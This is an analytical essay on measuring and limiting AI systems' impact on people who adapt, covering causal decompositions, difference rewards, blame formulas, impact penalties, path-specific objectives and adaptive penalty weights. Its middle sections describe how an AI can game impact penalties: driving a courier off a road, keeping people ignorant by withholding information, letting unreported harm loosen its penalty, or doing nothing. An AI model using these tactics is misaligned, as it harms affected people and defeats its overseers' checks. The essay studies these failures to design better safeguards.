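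A second test used six simulated agents moving through a network, where the team knew the right answers. Misestimating the probability that an agent acted at random by up to 0.05 had little effect on the results, but putting the possible actions in the wrong order could cause large errors. In the sepsis simulation, five other randomly chosen orders gave similar patterns. All five still satisfied noise monotonicity, so this check doesn't cover patients for whom no order is right.

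The decomposition paper also tested a language model that gives instructions to two simulated delivery robots. Forcing one robot to pick up a green object instead of a pink one raised the total reward from 183.2 to 199 in a sample run. The language model responded with a new delivery instruction, but its share of the effect was zero because it can't move anything itself. A second test changed the language model's instruction instead. The total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the robot's later actions.

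### When policies change too

In both papers, every agent has a fixed policy, so the clinician's rule for overriding the AI stays the same. This is also the case after a post-policy intervention in a causal game.

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to including learning. It splits the gradient that trains an agent into the influence of the agent's current policy, its own later learning and its peers' learning. In a simple zero-sum game, leaving out the term for the peers' learning made the agent perform worse as training went on. But a gradient describes how a small change in policy would alter future returns, so it doesn't divide up the effect of something that has already happened.

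No published method seems to do that for changed policies, but one can infer what it would need. Let $Y(a, \pi)$ be the expected outcome if the AI takes action $a$ and the others then follow rules $\pi$, and let $\pi_a$ be the rules they would learn after $a$. The total effect splits into

$$\underbrace{Y(a, \pi_a) - Y(a, \pi_{a_0})}_{\text{changed policies}} \;+\; \underbrace{Y(a, \pi_{a_0}) - Y(a_0, \pi_{a_0})}_{\text{policies held fixed}}.$$

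The existing decomposition can then divide the second part between actions and states.

Suppose the AI makes a glaring mistake with one patient, and the clinician, who used to follow 90% of its recommendations, now follows 60%. If patients recover 90% of the time when she follows the AI and 80% when she overrides it, expected recoveries among her next 100 patients fall from 89 to 86. A method that holds the rate at which she follows the AI fixed at 90% would attribute none of those three lost recoveries to the mistake.

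The analyst would need a record of the person's trust in the AI, or a model of how she forms it. The proofs cover only variables with a finite number of values, so her trust would have to be divided into bands. Noise monotonicity would also have to hold for her learning, which is doubtful. The assumption excludes someone who reacts strongly to all evidence, because she trusts the AI more than her colleagues do after a success and less after a failure.

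### Several AIs acting at once

When several AIs act together, designers often want to know what each one added. The usual tool is the *difference reward*, which compares the team's result with the result if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$ and the others had done exactly what they did:

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea in the late 1990s. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls an early version the "wonderful life utility", because it resembles asking what the world would have been like if the agent had never existed. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) warns that choosing the default can be a problem. One solution is to average over the actions the agent might have taken. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains teams of language models similarly, by comparing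 the joint result with the result when one model is missing.

Difference rewards work well in training. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained eight simulated firefighting units and computed each unit's reward by replaying a step of the fire without that unit's contribution. The burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, was 20.9%, compared with 26.6% when all units shared one reward. But if two units treat the same map cell in the same way, neither gets credit, because removing either one changes nothing.

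Moghaddasi also checked neural networks that estimate credit without replays. They predicted the team's results well, explaining about 90% of the variation, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than replays showed. A model that predicts the total accurately can therefore still be badly wrong about how much each action contributed.

Like every frozen comparison, the difference reward is a flawed measure of impact because it ignores how other agents respond. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) shows how large this omission can be. Six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each has a travel cost of 83, for a total of 498. Then a shortcut opens between the routes. The first driver to take it lowers his own cost to 81 but raises the total to 524. Drivers on the other route now have a cost of 93, so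 one of them takes the shortcut too, which lowers his cost to 92. Every driver now has a cost of 92, and the total is 552. The first driver's difference reward includes only the initial increase of 26, but the increase is 54 once the second driver has responded.

Wolpert and Tumer say that such side effects get worse when others can change their decisions in response. Yet *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* calls it "a crucial strength" of their utility that nobody has to work out how the rest of the system would have developed. This is a strength for a designer who wants a training signal that is easy to compute, but it makes the utility unsuitable for measuring an effect on agents that adapt.

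### Blame for joint side effects

Some side effects appear only when several machines act together. One warehouse robot with a large shelf can pass through a corridor without trouble, but several at once block it for the staff. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide the joint penalty $R$ according to how far each robot could have reduced it. Let $R_i^{\min}$ be the lowest penalty that robot $i$ could have brought about by changing only the features that matter for the side effect, such as the size of its shelf. With $R^*$ as the largest possible penalty and $\epsilon$ as a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

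$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R^* + \epsilon + R - R_i^{\min}\big), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\, R.$$

Suppose $R$ and $R^*$ are both 10. One robot could have lowered the penalty to 4, and the other couldn't have lowered it at all. Then $b$ is 8 for the first and 5 for the second, so their blame is about 6.2 and 3.8. Because the formula adds $R^*$ to each robot's score to keep the numbers positive, the robot that could do nothing still gets 38% of the blame. This makes the formula a poor measure of who was at fault, though it is still usable as a training signal.

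After the assignment, each robot plans again with its own penalty, putting its task first. In a test with two real robots, side effects occurred in 10.33% of the states they met, compared with 40.33% with no attempt at avoidance, 38.86% with a modified difference reward and 46.83% with a version of the considerate reward that Alamdari and colleagues proposed. The best-performing version also learned to extend its penalties to unfamiliar situations, so the blame formula may not explain the whole gap. The staff in the corridor don't adapt, and the method assumes that no robot's task interferes with another's and that a central monitor already knows how bad each side effect is.

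### Causal share and responsibility

Shares of an effect have to add up to the total, but responsibility doesn't. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a driver who braked at a yellow light and was hit by the lorry behind him. The paper defines someone as responsible for an outcome if he could have prevented it. By that definition both drivers are responsible, because the first could have prevented the crash by not braking and the second by braking, though few people would blame the first for obeying the light.

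The same definition can also leave nobody responsible. If three AI systems vote on a loan and all three reject it, none of them could have changed the result alone. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) studies this possibility.

Other rules assign responsibility according to each agent's capabilities or role. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes account of capabilities. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use roles in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If one component invents a fact and a verifier misses it, they blame the verifier. They collected 220 failures of AI systems with several components. Even with full records, automated methods identified the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time.

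Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using their decomposition to assign blame by what people could foresee. The clinician who accepted the bad recommendation at step 10 could have predicted the effect on her patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI would respond. If she couldn't, she would bear 73.5% of the blame. The other 26.5% of the effect passes through the AI's later actions, but that doesn't mean the AI's operator should be blamed for it.

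There is a good case that a person's free choice sometimes relieves an operator of responsibility, even when the operator's AI influenced that choice. An adult who has accurate information and decides for her own reasons is an agent in her own right, and she is often the last person who could have prevented the harm. If operators had to answer for everything people do after using their systems, they would have reason to withhold useful advice.

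But an AI that only advises or persuades, like the language model that directed the delivery robots, has all of its effect through the choices of others. If free choice always cleared the operator of responsibility, an operator could never be responsible for what its AI persuaded people to do. Operators can also foresee effects on a population that they can't foresee for a particular person. X could not have known which users would follow conservative activists after seeing them in the algorithmic feed, but it could have run an experiment to estimate how many would.

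The person's alternatives matter as well. The courier chose the back road freely, and one of the two splits assigns the entire loss of 7 to that choice. But the courier's only other option was to earn 8 on a road that the fleet had filled. A free choice is a much better defence for an operator when the person knew what the operator knew and had a decent alternative, and a causal share doesn't show whether either was true.

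Blaming whoever had the job of checking also gives operators a way to avoid responsibility for an unreliable AI. An operator could add a human reviewer, give her thirty seconds per case, and blame her whenever something went wrong.

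## What an AI learns to do when its impact on learners is penalised

To prevent harm rather than assign blame afterwards, a developer can add an impact measure to the AI's objective, so that the AI loses reward for its measured effect on others. The AI can then exploit any error in the measure.

The original courier loses 220 if the fleet drives every day for 30 days. The fleet's objective here is its own gain minus the courier's measured loss, with a penalty weight of 1. The table shows the fleet's choice between driving every day and staying off the road.

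| Measure | Penalty for driving every day | Fleet gains 2 a day (60) | Fleet gains 10 a day (300) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stepwise, courier's policy frozen | 24 | Drives | Drives |
| Courier's policy frozen from the start | 360 | Stays off | Stays off |
| True loss over the month | 220 | Stays off | Drives |
| True loss, including the month after the fleet leaves | 430 | Stays off | Stays off |

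Under the stepwise figure, the fleet can cause a loss of 220 for a gain of 60. The figure of 360 rules out a use in which the fleet gains 300 and the courier loses 220 that month, even though the operator could compensate the courier in full and keep 80. But the courier still avoids the clear road the next month, and once that month is counted, the gain no longer covers the courier's loss.

Changing the weight doesn't fix a bad measure, because the weight needed varies from case to case. Scaling the frozen figure of 24 up to the true loss of 220 takes a weight of about 9. If the back road were worth 15, the frozen figure would be 12 and the true loss 157, which takes a weight of about 13. Lindner and colleagues add that the range of useful weights can be very small. A designer who lowers the weight step by step may go straight from an AI that does nothing to one that does harm.

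### Driving the courier away, or keeping it

The stepwise penalty also gives the fleet a reason to make the courier leave the main road. While the courier is there, each day of driving gains the fleet 2 but incurs a penalty of 12. After the courier leaves, driving incurs no penalty. Suppose the fleet can jam the road so badly on day 1 that the courier earns only 4. The courier's estimate drops to 12, and it leaves the next morning. The total penalty falls from 24 to 16, although the courier still loses 219.

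An AI with an accurate measure and a good model of the courier behaves differently. If the fleet gains 14 a day and the penalty covers both months, the AI does best by driving every third day, which brings in 140 and incurs a penalty of 120. Driving every day would bring in 420 but incur a penalty of 430. With the fleet out every third day, the courier's estimate stays just above 13, so the courier never leaves. Its loss per day of fleet use rises from about 7 over the month to 12, because it is now on the road every time the fleet is.

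It is unclear whether the fleet is being considerate or managing the courier's beliefs. The courier averages 16 a day on the main road, more than the 13 it would average on the back road, so it is right to stay. Its estimate also averages 16, so it is right about the road's average pay. But it hasn't noticed the pattern in when the fleet uses the main road. If the fleet published its schedule, the courier could take the back road on fleet days and lose 70 instead of 120.

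A penalty on the courier's losses gives the fleet a reason to publish, because publishing saves it 50. If the penalty is instead on changes in the courier's behaviour, the fleet does better by keeping quiet, because the courier then takes the same route as it would have without the fleet. That silence could leave the courier worse off. If the back road really pays 22, the courier earns 480 under the every-third-day schedule, whereas daily driving would have led it to discover the better road and earn 632.

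The same ambiguity appears in a kitchen simulation in *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023), a paper on how AI systems change what others know or believe. A robot cooks a meal, and its reward includes the expected return of a person who uses the kitchen afterwards and can't see into closed cupboards. In one test the robot takes extra steps to put dishes and utensils back where she will look for them. In another it closes a cupboard that contains expired food, because she would eat the food if she saw it.

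Both actions help her, but the second works by keeping her ignorant. A considerate cook would have thrown the food away or warned her. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward penalises false beliefs only indirectly, through the losses that result from them. They note that keeping beliefs stable isn't a good substitute, because beliefs should change when the world does.

### Ways to lower the penalty

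An AI can keep a penalty on other agents' changes low by holding those agents still. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, trained simulated agents on a reward of this kind, though they wanted to make learning easier, not to limit impact. Let $z^j$ be the AI's estimate of its partner's strategy in encounter $j$. The AI maximises

$$(1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} - \beta\, d(z^j, z^{j-1}),$$

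where $d$ measures how far the strategy has moved since the last encounter and $\beta$ is a weight. The second term is in effect an impact penalty whose baseline is the partner's previous strategy.

The agents learned to keep their partners' behaviour stable. In one task, a speaker kept the same code for naming places only if the listener came close to it, and otherwise picked a new code at random. After about 250 encounters, the AI listener made the detour to the speaker every time. In a driving task, the AI established a convention of passing on the left and was the only agent tested that learned to avoid all collisions. Such stable conventions are useful, but the same reward would favour a porter who never finds a better routine. The partners also followed simple rules that gave the AI a way to keep them stable, which may not be true of people.

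Alexander Turner's post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* describes a more general form of the problem. If an AI is penalised for everything that differs from the baseline, it has a reason to restrain anyone who might react to it. Turner's remedy is to exempt people's reactions. In the comparison world, the AI does nothing, but people act as if they had seen what it really did. The courier in that world spends two days on a clear main road and 28 on the back road, and earns $2 \times 20 + 28 \times 13 = 404$. The real courier earned 380, so the fleet is penalised 24, and the other 196 is attributed to the courier's own choice.

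An AI with this exemption has no need to restrain people, but it can avoid a penalty by getting them to do the damage. Turner sees a trade-off between respecting people's autonomy and holding the AI responsible for what it leads them to do. He doubts that any formula free of value judgements can distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who decides to break it after the AI has acted. A reader replied that restraining people is itself a large effect, which a penalty could count. Counting it would help only if the measure covers people's freedom as well as, say, their earnings.

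An AI can also escape the penalty because of when its impact is measured. When rollouts include learning but last only a week, the courier's measured loss for the month is 73, so the fleet will accept a true loss of 220 for a gain of 3 a day. The considerate reward proposed by Alamdari and colleagues counts other agents' prospects only when the AI finishes its task, so an AI that expects a bad result may gain by never finishing. They prove that this can't happen if the AI loses some reward at every step, doesn't discount future rewards, and has some way to finish.

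The AI may also be able to change a stepwise baseline. For example, a robot's earlier barging can make gentle driving look just as bad. A baseline of full inaction is harder to manipulate, but it raises a puzzle discussed under Turner's post. If a new AI did nothing, its developers would probably conclude that it was broken and try another version, so the baseline would include the next AI's impact.

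The AI's remaining option is to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues expect the incentive to do nothing to grow with capability, because an AI that predicts the consequences of its actions in more detail will find more effects that would be penalised. Staying off the road is the right choice for a fleet that gains 2 a day, but a hospital can't accept a medicine-delivery robot that does nothing.

### Pretending to be harmed

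The affected agents can learn about the penalty too. Suppose the fleet gains 300 by driving and its penalty covers only the first month. It drives because it expects the courier to adapt and lose 220. A courier that refuses to leave the main road would lose 360, so the fleet stays away if it believes the courier will refuse. While it holds out, the courier loses 5 a day more than it would on the back road, but it still benefits overall if the fleet gives up within 18 days. An agent whose losses the AI can't observe directly could exaggerate them instead.

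This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no experiment seems to have tested it. The other agents in Alamdari and colleagues' experiments had fixed policies, so they couldn't bluff.

A developer could remove much of the incentive by penalising the AI only for what a courier would lose after adapting sensibly. Contract law often similarly excludes losses the victim could reasonably have avoided from damages. But this penalty requires a model of how the courier learns, and it gives the developer an interest in assuming that everyone adapts easily.

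### Removing the motive

Instead of penalising influence, a developer can remove the AI's reason to seek it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to harm it by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might qualify. Their AI chooses its action $a$ to maximise

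$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}}),$$

where $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is how the delicate part would have developed if the AI had taken a default action $\bar{a}$. Changing people's beliefs can't raise this reward, because the calculation ignores the change.

In one demonstration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in. When a path-specific agent considers pushing him, it values the short path as if he were still there, so it takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

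When the default is to leave people as they are, this amounts to a frozen comparison, now used in a training objective. Leaving out what people learn is useful here, because an AI that gets no credit for their learning has no reason to steer it.

An AI can still influence a learner when its objective gives it no incentive to do so. Suppose the fleet isn't penalised for its impact, and gains 2 a day while it shares the road with the courier and 5 a day once the courier has gone. If the fleet jams the road on day 1, it loses 1, but the courier leaves a day sooner, which gains the fleet 3. A path-specific objective doesn't count the 3, so the fleet doesn't jam the road. It still drives every day for a gain of 2, and the courier still leaves and loses 220.

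Farquhar and colleagues found the same limit in a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that an AI with no incentive to change it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. The experiment on X's feed gives some reason for doubt. The algorithm shifted users' political priorities, though not their party allegiance, and could have done so without any incentive to change their politics.

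### Planning only a short way ahead

A short planning horizon removes an AI's motive for influence that benefits it only later. Under the frozen stepwise penalty, a fleet that gains 2 a day accepts 24 in penalties to get 28 days without any. If it planned only one day ahead, it would weigh a gain of 2 against a penalty of 12 and stay off the road. With the same one-day horizon and a gain of 13 a day, it would drive, and the courier would leave even though the fleet hadn't planned for that. A short horizon also doesn't prevent influence that brings an immediate gain, such as clickbait.

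Short horizons are also hard to enforce. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often unclear whether a system is short-sighted. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, each recommender learns to predict immediate clicks, but every ten steps, copies of the best performers replace the worst. Recommenders whose users have become predictable tend to score well, so the selection rewards influence on users even though the training signal doesn't. A company that keeps whichever version of its product did best over three months could have the same effect.

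### Limits instead of penalties

A limit restricts the influence directly, so nobody has to decide how much a unit of the courier's loss is worth to the fleet. Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty weight can be read as how heavily the AI is penalised for breaking an implied limit, so limits and penalties are closely related.

*Slack* is one way to set a limit. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* describes a method that lets the AI fall short of its best task performance by a set amount, the slack, and minimises side effects within that allowance. With 10% slack, a fleet that could gain 300 must still gain 270, which takes 27 days of driving. Its least harmful choice is to skip the first three days, which lowers the courier's loss only from 220 to 199. The survey warns that the method doesn't suit safety-critical harms, because it puts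 the task first.

A direct cap on harm is stricter but still leaves the AI a motive to gain as much as it can within the cap. If the courier may lose at most 150 in the month, the fleet can stay off the main road for ten days and then drive on it for 20. The courier loses $2 \times 12 + 18 \times 7 = 150$ and ends the month avoiding the main road. The cap doesn't count what the courier loses after that month.

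Other methods in the survey restrict which features of the environment the AI may change. If the fleet must never change the courier's choice of road, the fleet can drive on at most a third of days in the long run. The courier then keeps its route and loses 12 each time the fleet drives.

### Adjusting the penalty as losses arrive

Overman and Bayati let experience set the penalty weight. At each step, several overseers score every available action, and the AI chooses the one with the highest value of

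$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

Here $U$ is the AI's own score for the action, $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$, and $a_0$ is a safe baseline action. After the action, someone observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes to

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate of loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The weight rises after harm and falls slowly while nothing goes wrong.

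If a weight of $\bar\lambda$ is always enough to make the AI choose the baseline, the average loss over the first $n$ steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

This guarantee holds for any sequence of situations the AI meets, so it doesn't depend on predicting how people adapt. With $\bar\lambda = 0.8$, $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a target of 5%, the guarantee is 14% after 100 steps and 5.9% after 1,000.

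In a text-based adventure game with labelled ethical violations, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produced violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% over runs of 100 steps, compared with 21.5% without any penalty. At the 15% target, the AI earned about the same reward as it did without the penalty.

The guarantee limits observed harm but doesn't change what the AI would gain from hidden harm. If nobody records a loss, the weight falls and the AI gets more freedom. False reports of loss raise the weight and restrict the AI. With a target of 5%, one report of maximum loss raises the weight as much as 19 steps with no reported loss lower it.

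It is also harder to assume that the baseline action is harmless when the AI affects learners. Once the courier has left the main road, it loses 7 a day even if the fleet stays off. In the game, Overman and Bayati count only the violations that the AI could have avoided at that step. If we apply the same rule to the courier, only days 1 and 2 count as violations. That is 6.7% of the month, so a 10% target allows the entire loss of 220.

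Slow responses weaken the guarantee too. Overman and Bayati prove that if losses take up to $D$ steps to appear, the bound rises by $D/n$. For a bank that makes one decision a day and waits six months to learn the result, this adds about 49 percentage points to the bound after a year and 5 after ten years. They also say the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average.

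### Influence that people want

People use tutors, therapists and fitness coaches because they want to change. A penalty on all influence would make an AI tutor useless, and a path-specific objective that treated everything in a pupil's mind as delicate would give the tutor no reason to teach. The designer has to separate the influence the pupil asked for from the rest. For example, the tutor's goal could include the pupil's knowledge of fractions, while the pupil's attachment to the tutor is still treated as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

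Consent, which seems the natural test of whether an AI's influence is acceptable, is hard to apply when a person's preferences change after they give it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but obeying would make her earlier request pointless. Her later wish also deserves less weight if the assistant caused it, perhaps by soothing her worries about her health because that made her easier to satisfy.

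Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about changes in their own preferences. Alice could then say that she is willing to learn to like vegetables but doesn't want the assistant to make her care less about her health. Such statements are more informative than a score for each meal. But the proposal leaves open whether she may later change these instructions, and who should decide if she and her earlier self disagree.

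Consent is most convincing when a person gives it before the influence begins, understands the methods and can stop at any time. She can't fully know what she will value afterwards, so agreeing to a way of teaching makes more sense than agreeing to a particular set of future values. Approval afterwards is weaker evidence, because successful manipulation produces it too. Someone like Alice could ask a friend who doesn't use the assistant to review the arrangement after three months. Children need a parent or school to decide for them at first, and should have more say as they get older.

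One person's consent doesn't cover everyone the AI affects. A user can agree to a feed that changes her opinions, but her friends haven't agreed to the opinions she passes on. The fleet's customers can't consent for the courier. When an AI influences a whole town, asking everyone individually is impractical, and a single refusal would block even changes that nearly everyone wants. A public decision with a right of appeal is more workable, but it has to include people like the courier, who are made worse off by a service they don't use.
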